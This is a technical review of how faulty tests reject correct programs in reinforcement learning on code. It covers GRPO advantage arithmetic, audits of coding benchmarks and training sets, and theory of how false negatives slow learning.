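# When tests reject correct programs: false negatives as reward noise in reinforcement learning on code

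## How tests become rewards, and how a correct program can score zero

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having it attempt a problem several times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. For programming problems, the check is usually a set of tests. A script runs the model's code on prepared inputs and compares the output with prepared answers, and no person reads the code. Computing the reward this way takes little computation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports that RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models.

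Tests pass some broken programs and fail some correct ones. A correct program that fails is a false negative. This can happen because the program printed a different valid answer from the one the test expected, because the test's stored answer is wrong, or because the program ran out of time on a busy machine. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it treats a false negative the same way as a broken program.

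### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy amounts to a probability distribution over outputs, so the model is more likely to write some programs than others for a given problem. Training shifts that distribution. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of training into four steps: sampling, scoring, normalising and updating.

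The policy first reads a problem statement and writes a group of programs for it, each called a rollout. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, sampled 8 rollouts per programming problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, sampled 16 for each of 32 questions, or 512 per training step.

A verifier then turns each rollout into a reward. For code, the verifier is the test suite together with the program that runs it and compares outputs. The problem statement shows a few example inputs and outputs, but most of the tests are hidden from the policy. Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

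Under this all-or-nothing rule, a single faulty test cancels the reward of a correct program, however many other tests it passes. The risk grows with the number of tests. Suppose each test wrongly fails a correct program once in a thousand runs, independently of the others. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has three tests per task, so a correct program would lose its reward 0.3% of the time. The extended version, MBPP+, has roughly a hundred tests per task according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), so a correct program would lose its reward almost 10% of the time. Extra tests catch more wrong programs, but each one is also another chance to reject a correct one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) uses a softer rule in which the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a correct program that fails one faulty test out of three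 loses only a third of its reward.

The raw rewards do not go straight into the update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, first compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, A_i is its advantage, and G is the number of rollouts in the group. The mean and standard deviation cover only that group's rewards. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need.

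GRPO raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one (*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, 2025). When rewards are 0 or 1 and a group has mixed results, every program that passed becomes more likely and every program that failed becomes less likely. In *DeepSeekMath*, every token (a word or a fragment of one) in an output carries the same advantage, so a sound algorithm loses probability along with the one line that made the program fail a test.

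If all rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This includes an all-zero group, in which no rollout earned a reward, whether the programs were all wrong or faulty tests rejected correct ones.

### The habit of trusting the tests

Researchers trained models on test results before the name RLVR existed. In an early example, *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce Research gave a program +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. *Tulu 3* (2024) supplied the name, and the approach spread after *DeepSeek-R1* in 2025. Researchers have tended to treat test results as ground truth. Le and colleagues wrote that unit tests "directly exhibit functional correctness", and *DeepSeek-R1* describes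 the results of predefined test cases as "objective feedback on correctness". In November 2026, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* still called passing the public tests a necessary, though not sufficient, condition of correctness, which implies that no correct program fails them.

Developers try to filter out faulty tests. For several thousand contest problems whose original tests are not public, DeepSeek-AI had a language model write programs that generate test cases, then used submissions known to be correct to remove invalid cases. This removes only the faults that those submissions expose, so a correct program that works differently from all of them can still fail because of a fault they missed.

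### A valid path that fails

Consider a task that asks for any shortest path between two points in a graph, that is, a network of nodes joined by edges. In one test the graph has four nodes and four edges: A–B, A–C, B–D and C–D. Two shortest paths lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. The author of the problem ran a single solution, got the path through B, and stored it. The test then compares text with text:

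```python
passed = output.strip() == "A B D"
```

A policy writes eight programs for this task. Four are wrong because they use depth-first search, which finds a path but often not the shortest one, and they fail other hidden tests with larger graphs. The other four are correct. Three of them visit B before C and print the stored path. The fourth visits C first, prints `A C D`, and scores 0.

The group now has three rewards of 1 and five of 0. GRPO gives all five programs that scored 0 the same negative advantage, so the program that went through C becomes less likely along with the four broken ones.

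The test in this example is over-specified because it requires something that the task statement does not. Programming contests avoid this problem with a special judge, a small program that checks the answer itself. Here it would check that the path runs from A to D along at most two existing edges. Special judges take work to write, and collections of training problems often include only stored outputs. Wang and colleagues excluded interactive problems and those that need a special judge, partly to reduce both false positives and false negatives in the reward. Such a filter helps only where someone has noticed that the task has several right answers.

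Rad and colleagues rightly attribute part of the difficulty to programming itself, since a task can have many correct implementations, while a short-answer mathematics problem has a fixed answer. Variety in the code does no harm by itself, because a test that checks only behaviour will accept either a loop or a recursion. But correct programs can be rejected when they differ in something the verifier can observe, such as the text they print, the order of a list, the type of a returned value, or how long they take to run.

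### Two errors and their rates

Here, a program is correct if it does what the problem statement asks on every input the statement allows. A program can be correct or incorrect, and it can pass or fail the tests, which gives four cases. The numbers are from the shortest-path group.

| | Tests pass (reward 1) | Tests fail (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | true positive: 3 | false negative: 1 |
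| **Program is incorrect** | false positive: 0 | true negative: 4 |

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct programs that the verifier rejects, here 1 in 4, or 25%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts, here 0 in 4. Each rate is calculated from its own row of the table. Rad and colleagues combine them in Youden's J, a measure from medical statistics that equals 1 − FNR − FPR and shows how well the verifier separates correct from incorrect programs. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect programs equally often, and negative for one that passes incorrect programs more often than correct ones. In the example, J is 0.75.

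The FNR is easily confused with the share of rejected programs that are correct, which is calculated from the right-hand column. In the example that share is 20%, which happens to be close to the FNR, but it changes with the quality of the policy even when the verifier stays the same. With the FNR at 25% and the FPR at zero, fewer than 3% of rejected programs are correct if the policy writes correct programs 10% of the time. If it writes them 90% of the time, the figure is 69%, because a strong policy produces few real failures and mistaken rejections make up most of the total. Anyone reading an audit therefore has to check which of the two figures it reports, and for which model's programs.

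### Random, problem-level and output-dependent errors

Two verifiers with the same FNR can have very different effects on training. The rate doesn't measure whether the same program would fail again, whether every other correct program for the problem would also fail, or whether the policy could avoid the failure. These differences separate three kinds of error.

A random error strikes afresh each time, regardless of the problem and of how the program is written. Time limits can produce one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a short reward function that runs the candidate code with a limit of three seconds and contains these lines:

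```python
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    return 0.0
```

Suppose that the sandbox, the isolated environment where the tests run, occasionally stalls because the machine is overloaded. Any correct program running at that moment exceeds the time limit and scores 0, but would score 1 if run again a minute later. Few timeouts are this independent of the program. A slow but correct program is more likely to time out than a fast one, so the error depends partly on how the program is written.

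A problem-level error sits in the tests of one problem and returns whenever training comes back to that problem. Take a task that asks for the number of days between two dates. The reference solution, the program supplied with the problem and presumed correct, forgets that 1900 was not a leap year, and the stored answer is one day too high:

```python
assert days_between("1900-01-01", "1901-01-01") == 366   # should be 365
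```

No correct program can pass a test whose expected answer is wrong. If the policy writes only correct programs, or correct ones mixed with ordinary failures, every rollout in the group scores zero. If one rollout makes the same leap-year mistake as the test and passes the other tests, only that rollout earns the reward, so the group contains a false positive as well as false negatives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* stresses that errors from weak tests are persistent, because the same wrong program passes every time the policy writes it. Errors from a wrong expected answer are also persistent, because the test rejects a correct program every time.

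An output-dependent error is triggered by some feature of the program or its output. For example, a task might require an average without specifying the number of decimal places. If the stored answer is `0.50` and the verifier compares character by character, a program that prints `0.5` fails. The policy can learn to avoid this error, because a program that prints two decimal places passes, and sampling will eventually produce one. GRPO then reinforces printing two decimal places.

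The shortest-path test is output-dependent too, since a correct program passes if it visits B before C. It also belongs to one problem and recurs whenever that problem does, so the categories partly overlap. Some correct programs pass this test, while none pass the leap-year test.

The research literature usually divides errors into random and systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the output is correct, it is independent of both the problem and the output, and systematic if it is a function of them. Problem-level and output-dependent errors are therefore both systematic. For false negatives in code, they are worth separating because a policy can adapt to an overly strict format check but has no legitimate way to pass when the answer key is wrong.

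Mistakes in test results can also cluster. Plesner and colleagues represent the results for one problem as a grid with a row for each rollout and a column for each test. A mistake can flip one cell, a whole row, a whole column or the entire grid. A wrong stored answer affects a column, because the same bad test grades every rollout. In their controlled experiments, though, Plesner and colleagues draw the flips anew each time a problem comes up, and they say that this does not model persistent blind spots in a verifier. Even a flipped column in these experiments therefore differs from the leap-year test, which stays wrong each time the problem comes up.

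The kind of error also affects how far a measurement can be trusted. Egashira and colleagues point out that the FNR and the FPR stay constant throughout training under random error, but under systematic error they can drift as the policy's programs change. Once the policy has learned to print two decimals, the FNR of the averaging test falls to zero, although the test is the same. The training reward rises too, even though the programs are no more correct than before. To see real progress, researchers need the oracle reward, the average reward that an error-free verifier would give to the same programs. They can compute it only where they have a verifier they trust, which is why so many of the controlled studies use arithmetic or short exercises.

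## Audits: how often test suites reject correct programs, and why

To find false negatives, an auditor needs evidence other than the test results that a rejected program is correct. This evidence can come from the reference solution, from human submissions that an official judge accepted, from a person or model comparing failed attempts with the task statement, or from a new program written to solve the task correctly in a different way. Researchers have audited both training sets, whose tests supply rewards, and benchmarks, whose tests only produce scores. Most of the human checking has been on benchmarks, and training data may have different error rates.

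### How auditors find false negatives

Running the reference solution against the tests is the method that takes the least effort. Many training sets for coding agents take their tasks from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each task pairs a reported problem, or issue, with the tests that developers added when they fixed it, and the model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. Collections usually admit a task if the reference patch passes the tests and the unpatched code fails them. This check catches tests that reject their own reference solution. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) found seven such cases among 138 draft tasks for a Python benchmark. The check cannot catch tests that accept the reference but reject other correct programs, or wrong expected outputs that the reference itself produced, as in the leap-year example.

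SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 GitHub tasks, gives an idea of how much this check misses. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a stricter version that runs each reference patch three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and admits only tasks whose results stay the same. This version admitted 2,272 SWE-Gym tasks and so excluded at most 166. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, found 1,091 SWE-Gym tasks with a test that rejects a reasonable alternative fix, so at least 925 of those must have passed the three-run check.

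Replaying human submissions gives a direct estimate of the FNR. Contest websites usually keep their tests secret but publish submissions with the official verdicts, so an auditor can run accepted submissions on a dataset's substitute tests and count the rejections. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for CodeContests, a widely used training set. They replayed 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, which took more than 300 million program runs. On over 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the incorrect ones.

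Replay needs such submissions, which in practice exist only for contest problems, and people don't write the same programs as a language model. Also, when a stricter test rejects an accepted submission, the test may be faulty, or the submission may have a bug that the official tests missed. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, favour the second explanation for the accepted submissions that their added tests reject. Programs presumed correct do turn out to have bugs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review*, audited the labels of programs from three small benchmarks and later found counterexamples to 79 programs that had passed the audit.

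The third method is to read the task, the tests and the failed attempts. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 GitHub tasks that software engineers selected from 1,699 candidates in 2024, partly to exclude unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks.

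That figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. If all the other tasks were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Faulty tests seem to be more common in tasks that models fail. In a sample of SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts, and in 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

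Auditors' verdicts also depend on the rules they use to classify programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an audit of 2,821 programs from training runs that had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. The auditors first classified 68.84% of them as truly wrong, but as they refined their rules, the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. They attributed the rest to causes other than the model, such as extra tests that reject correct code, inputs that the task does not allow, differences in convention and resource limits. They also warn that a test is not necessarily broken when every program fails it, since several training runs can settle on the same wrong convention.

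Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the tests for the reported problem and compare every assertion (a single check within a test) with the issue. When either model flagged an assertion, coding agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the flagged detail, then ran the tests. A task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected such a patch, which happened for 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged this way.

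Execution proves that the test rejects the patch, but someone still has to judge whether the patch is a reasonable answer to the issue. In one disputed task, the issue reports a problem with how a function treats zero-dimensional arrays, but the hidden test also calls it with the integer 5. The two models disagreed about whether a correct fix has to handle integers. Two of the researchers checked a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that 33 of 45 suspected assertions tested something that neither the issue nor the code determined, so 55% may be somewhat high. The audit seems to have missed few such tests, since only two of 79 cleared tasks chosen at random for closer examination turned out to have one.

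### Wrong expected outputs and invalid inputs

Established benchmarks also contain faulty references like the one in the leap-year example. Siddeeq and colleagues report that an earlier audit of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, found defective references in 11% of the problems.

In contest training sets, tests often reject correct programs because the inputs are invalid. CodeContests includes many tests made by mutating existing inputs, which can violate the problem's constraints. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do a set of tasks, so that each comes after the tasks it depends on, and guarantee that the dependencies contain no cycle. If a mutation adds a cycle, no valid order exists, but the dataset still stores the reference solution's output as the expected answer. Another correct program may fail the test because it prints something else, crashes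 or never stops.

For each problem, Wang, Liu and colleagues had a language model write a program that checks whether an input obeys the stated limits. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated CodeContests tests passed this check. With about a hundred tests per problem, a few invalid inputs can make a problem unsolvable under an all-or-nothing reward. Shi and colleagues removed invalid inputs before rerunning correct C++ submissions. On problems with a single right answer, the remaining CodeContests tests accepted 98.96% of these submissions. The two studies used different samples of problems, but their results suggest that invalid inputs cause most of the false negatives on such problems.

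### One stored answer where several are valid

The ordering problem can also have many correct answers. With *n* tasks and no dependencies, all *n*! orders are correct. CodeContests includes many problems with several valid answers but no special judges to check them. Wang, Liu and colleagues name this and invalid inputs as main reasons why the tests for thousands of its problems reject nearly every correct submission.

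The number of rejections from this cause alone is harder to determine. For problems that need a special judge, Shi and colleagues found that CodeContests accepted 84.73% of correct submissions and TACO, another training set, accepted 82.67%, compared with 98.96% and 96.46% on ordinary problems. But they had already removed invalid inputs and supplied repaired special judges, so simple text comparison cannot explain the remaining gap. Their test of CodeContests+, the repaired version of CodeContests, isolates the effect better. CodeContests+ already had model-written special judges, some of them faulty, and correcting these raised the acceptance of correct submissions from 95.50% to 96.62%, which removed about a quarter of the remaining false negatives.

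### Strict comparison of text and numbers

Some tests require an exact wording that the model cannot know. One SWE-Gym task, from the Python data analysis library pandas, is to add a warning when a user passes JSON text directly to the function `read_json`. The issue does not give the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' own two-sentence warning. The coding agents that Zhang and colleagues used as auditors wrote working patches with different wording, and the test rejected them.

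Another task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue specifies the type of error to raise when a user removes a permission that does not exist, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The 9-billion-parameter model solved this task in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the task statement, the model succeeded in seven. Requirements for exact strings contributed to about a fifth of the 1,091 faulty SWE-Gym tasks.

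The available rates for numeric answers come from mathematics, where the verifier compares a final answer with an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The averaging test in the previous section, which rejected `0.5`, has the same weakness, but the mathematics figures don't measure how often this happens in code.

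### Names and behaviour the task never states

Developers normally write tests to check the change they have made, and have no reason to allow for other ways of making it. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, to read Python's type hints. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, although that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that reads type hints correctly without a function of that name fails on the import, before the tests check any behaviour. OpenAI found tests that enforce unstated implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited.

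A test can also cover more than the task asks for. A change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues at once, but the benchmark's task statement describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI found tests for unstated functionality in 18.8% of the audited tasks.

The same faults appear in training data. About half of the faulty SWE-Gym tasks have tests for behaviour that the issue does not ask for, and about a fifth have tests that depend on an unspecified interface, such as a function name. A task can have several faults. Siddeeq and colleagues found tests for unstated behaviour in 28 of their 138 draft benchmark tasks, so this fault is not limited to tests taken from GitHub.

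The audit with the most human effort covered SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 longer GitHub tasks with rewritten instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Software agents under human supervision put the share at 27.4%, and engineers who examined the same suspicious tasks put it at 34.1%. Both figures include tasks whose tests are too weak.

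In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published two further audits and a repaired benchmark. In the first audit, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch without running anything. It looked for six patterns:

- requirements in the tests that the instruction omits
- instructions that the tests contradict
- details of the tests or solution copied into the instruction
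- changed behaviour that no test exercises
- data files that the tests read but nobody created
- grading lists that name a whole test file instead of individual tests

This audit flagged 161 tasks after human review. For the second audit, the researchers ran four combinations of models and agent software on every task. A language model then read each failed attempt, with its patch and test results, and judged whether the attempting model or the task caused the failure. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, bringing the total to 200.

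One of these tasks is to write a scanner that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The scanner should use the name of an application's directory if it cannot read the application's name. Two of the four combinations wrote scanners that did this and reported `Sample.app`. The test accepts only `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step missing from the instruction. None of the original attempts solved the task. After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems they tested solved it.

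Some of the 200 tasks were flagged for copied solution details or untested behaviour, which make a task too easy rather than cause false negatives, and 43 needed no change once engineers had examined them. A final review then covered the whole benchmark, including tasks that neither audit had flagged. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 141 tasks mainly because of unstated requirements and 15 because the instruction contradicted the tests, together 21% of the benchmark. An independent audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at a similar 15–24%.

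### Time limits and unstable execution

A correct program can also fail because of the machine or the grading script. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a training problem for which the researchers generated extra tests. The tests caught some wrong programs, but the inputs were so large that most correct solutions timed out. In the code that Farrag reused from an earlier study, the time limit included the time needed to start a new process, so many correct programs failed their own tests on a busy Windows machine.

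SWE-Bench Pro had several faults of this kind. Its script for Go programs tested the whole repository, which caused timeouts and memory failures unrelated to the patch. In other tasks, the testing tool started up to 128 parallel workers for a small test file, crashed and reported that no tests had run. In 44 runs, an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, so the grader could not install the tests and the attempt failed. Dan and colleagues list 247 tasks mainly under faults in the grading setup or environment, their largest category. But most of those entries record a change to a grading script, which does not prove that the old script rejected a correct patch.

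Flaky tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that research on ordinary software development attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to them. That figure is a share of failures, not an FNR, and it does not come from training sets. Running the reference solution repeatedly removes the worst cases, but a test that fails a correct program one time in ten will still pass three runs in a row 73% of the time.

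### What the percentages measure

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 400 are correct, and the verifier has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 0. The verifier rejects 80 of the correct programs and all 600 incorrect ones. An auditor who examined only these 680 rejections would report that 11.8% were mistakes, although the verifier rejects 20% of correct programs.

In general, if *p* is the share of rollouts that are correct:

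share of rejections that are wrong = p × FNR / (p × FNR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR))

The formula helps in reading a well-known figure from mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, from the work on a verifier called TinyV, in which 38.5% were in fact correct. This is not an FNR, and nobody can recover the FNR from it without knowing how many answers were correct in total. If the FPR was zero, the same 38.5% is consistent with all of these:

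| Share of all answers that were correct | Implied FNR |
|---|---|
| 40% | 94% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 90% | 7% |

*CodeAssay* provides data for estimating both rates in code. Siddeeq and colleagues graded 1,890 programs that language models had written for their benchmark, first with the tests from before their audit and then with the revised tests. The revised tests changed 87 results from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail. The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but among models given the standard prompt, the gap between the best and the worst grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

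The old tests had rejected about 170 programs. If the new tests are right, about half of those rejections (87) were mistakes. But the new tests accept about 1,724 programs, so the old tests' FNR was only 5%. Because the models were strong, a low FNR was enough to make half of the rejections wrong. Even 5% may overstate the FNR of the old benchmark as people used it, because the models worked from the corrected task descriptions and the old tests partly matched the original descriptions.

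Zhang and colleagues report that 55% of SWE-Gym tasks have a test that rejects at least one reasonable fix. Some of those tests reject every fix a model is likely to write, and others reject only an unusual one, so the figure is a poor guide to how many correct programs lose their reward.

### Audits and a changing policy

Nearly all of these rates come from a fixed set of programs, but the FNR can change during training as the policy writes different programs. It falls when the policy learns a required format, as with the averaging test. It can rise if the policy starts solving harder tasks, because a faulty test produces no false negatives until it receives a correct program. The second audit of SWE-Bench Pro found 39 tasks that the first had missed, partly because some faults become visible only when a capable model writes a reasonable solution. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study of a different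 kind of verifier, which judges responses without a reference answer. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An audit of the starting model's programs therefore cannot establish the FNR at the end of training; auditors would have to examine fresh rollouts from later versions of the policy.

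## Theory: what a rejected correct program does to the update

In the shortest-path example, the policy writes four correct programs and four wrong ones, and a faulty test rejects one of the correct ones. With error-free tests, the mean reward would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so GRPO would give each correct program an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The false negative lowers the mean to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, which changes all eight advantages:

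| Programs | Advantage with error-free tests | Advantage with one false negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, accepted | +1 | +1.29 |
| 1 correct, rejected | +1 | −0.77 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.77 |

(Some training software uses the sample standard deviation, which makes all these advantages about 6% smaller.)

The false negative penalises a correct program and also reduces the penalty on incorrect programs, so the update discourages them less.

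Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity that shows where the loss arises. When rewards are 0 or 1, the GRPO update on one problem is:

update = σ × (average direction of accepted programs − average direction of rejected programs)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and a program's direction is the change in the model's parameters that makes that program more likely. In the example, the update shrinks mainly because one of the five rejected programs is correct, which reduces the difference in directions. If all correct programs share one direction and all wrong programs share another, the difference falls to four-fifths of its clean size. The slight drop in σ then brings the update to 77% of its clean size.

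### The advantage gap

Rad and colleagues generalise this arithmetic to any pair of error rates. A correct program earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns it with probability FPR. The difference in expected reward is therefore 1 − FNR − FPR, which is Youden's J.

GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards, so the difference stays at J. It then divides both by σ. In a large group, no single rollout has much influence on the mean or on σ, so the derivation can treat them as constants:

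expected advantage of a correct program − expected advantage of a wrong program = J / σ

The share of programs that pass is q = FPR + J·a, so the 0-or-1 reward has standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). In the example, J is 0.75 and σ is 0.484, so the gap is J/σ = 1.55. This matches the table, where the four correct programs average +0.77 and the wrong ones −0.77. With error-free tests, the gap is 2.

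To get from one update to a whole training run, Rad and colleagues treat each problem as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice named after slot machines. The policy chooses among a few recurring ways of solving the problem, and training shifts probability between them. In the simplest version there are only two options, a correct one and a wrong one, and accuracy changes at this rate:

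da/dt = η · (J / σ) · a²(1 − a)²

Here η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. The factor a(1 − a) appears twice. First, GRPO compares correct programs with wrong ones, so the update is small when either kind is rare. Second, the update acts on the log-odds of writing a correct program, and a given change in log-odds moves the probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

Everything on the right except J is positive while accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

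- If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%.
- If J is zero, accuracy has no systematic tendency to rise or fall, and only chance moves it.
- If J is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow learning but don't change its end point. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.3, so in this model the policy still reaches perfect accuracy, provided it sometimes writes a correct program at the start. This result assumes unlimited training, so slower learning still produces a worse policy when a developer stops after a fixed number of steps.

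### The cost of false negatives at different accuracies

The speed of learning follows from the advantage gap. If the FPR is zero, J equals 1 − FNR, the pass rate is J·a, and σ is √(J·a(1 − J·a)). With error-free tests, J is 1 and σ is √(a(1 − a)). The other factors in the learning equation are the same in both cases, so dividing one gap by the other gives the relative speed:

speed with false negatives / speed with error-free tests = √J · √((1 − a) / (1 − J·a))

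| Accuracy on the problem | FNR 5% | FNR 20% | FNR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 88% | 76% |
| 50% | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 36% |
| 99% | 40% | 20% | 12% |

False negatives do little harm while most programs are wrong, because there are few correct programs to reject. When nearly all programs are correct, false negatives make the few real failures hard to distinguish from rejected correct programs. Suppose that 99% of programs are correct. With error-free tests, one program in a hundred fails, and GRPO gives it an advantage of about −10. With an FNR of 20%, about 21 in a hundred fail, 20 of them correct, and each of the 21 gets an advantage of about −2. The wrong program's penalty is a fifth as large as before, and the 20 correct programs receive the same penalty.

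Integrating the learning equation over a training run gives the total delay. With a false negative rate of 20%, going from 10% to 50% accuracy takes 1.16 times as many steps as it would with error-free tests. Going from 50% to 90% takes about 1.5 times as many, and going from 90% to 99% takes 3.4 times as many.

False negatives therefore slow the end of training. Let e = 1 − a be the remaining error. With error-free tests, σ shrinks along with e, and the learning equation becomes approximately de/dt = −η·e^1.5, so the error falls in proportion to 1/t². With false negatives, σ never falls to zero, because the tests reject some programs even from a perfect policy. The equation then becomes de/dt = −η·(J/σ)·e², and the error falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth multiplies the total number of training steps by about 3.2 with error-free tests and by ten with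 false negatives.

Rad and colleagues give a speed ratio (their equation 9) proportional to 1/J, which would mean that a worse verifier speeds up learning. The ratio appears to be inverted, since they then say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Even the corrected ratio, J, leaves out the change in σ. Once that change is included, with false negatives alone and a J of 0.5, training needs 1.5 times as many steps at 10% accuracy and 3.3 times as many at 90%. The number of steps exactly doubles only at an accuracy of two-thirds.

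False positives have the opposite pattern, doing the most harm at low accuracy and little near mastery. Without false negatives, learning runs at √J · √(a / (1 − J(1 − a))) of clean speed. Rad and colleagues trained a model that began at about 13% accuracy and found that false negatives did less damage than false positives at the same J. They say that the 1/t and 1/t² results support this finding, but those results imply the reverse, because false negatives, not false positives, remove the faster decay. The speed formulas explain the finding better. At 13% accuracy and a J of 0.3, learning runs at 52% of clean speed with false negatives alone and at 23% with false positives alone.

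### All-zero groups and small groups

The formulas above assume large groups, but training often uses groups of 8 or 16. In a small group, false negatives can remove every reward. A rollout earns a reward with probability a(1 − FNR) if the FPR is zero, so a group of G rollouts earns none with probability:

(1 − a(1 − FNR))^G

For groups of eight, this gives:

| True pass rate | All-zero groups, no errors | All-zero groups, FNR 40% |
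|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 78% |
| 10% | 43% | 61% |
| 25% | 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 6% |

At a true pass rate of 25%, false negatives raise the share of all-zero groups from 10% to 27%. Larger groups help, since with 16 rollouts the share rises only from 1% to 7%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the batch full by replacing groups whose rewards are all equal, but this takes more computation. In the 25% case, false negatives would make DAPO sample about 24% more groups to fill the same batch.

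In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 difficult mathematics problems, with a group of eight rollouts for each problem. Early in training, their rule-based verifier found no correct answer in 50% of groups, compared with 35% when two language models rechecked the answers. So in about 15% of groups, the policy could have learned from a correct answer that the verifier rejected. This gap narrowed later in training.

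Groups in which every rollout passes are just as uninformative. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates. When 99% of programs are correct, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct programs. With an FNR of 20%, false negatives give most of these groups mixed rewards, and GRPO then favours some correct programs over others for no reason. If the errors are random, these updates cancel out on average, but they add noise to training.

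Bay and Yearick's identity also gives the average update for a group of any size, because the number of passing programs in a group follows a binomial distribution. If the FPR is zero and the errors are random, the speed ratio becomes:

(average σ at pass rate J·a) / (average σ at pass rate a) × (1 − a) / (1 − J·a)

The second fraction is the share of rejected programs that are really wrong. For an FNR of 20%, the speeds relative to error-free training are:

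| Accuracy on the problem | Very large groups | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 82% |
| 50% | 82% | 81% |
| 90% | 53% | 68% |
| 99% | 20% | 64% |

On hard problems, false negatives slow learning more when groups are small. Such a group rarely contains more than one correct program, and rejecting the only one removes the whole update. The relative speed then approaches 1 − FNR instead of the square root of 1 − FNR. With an FNR of 40%, that is 60% instead of 77%.

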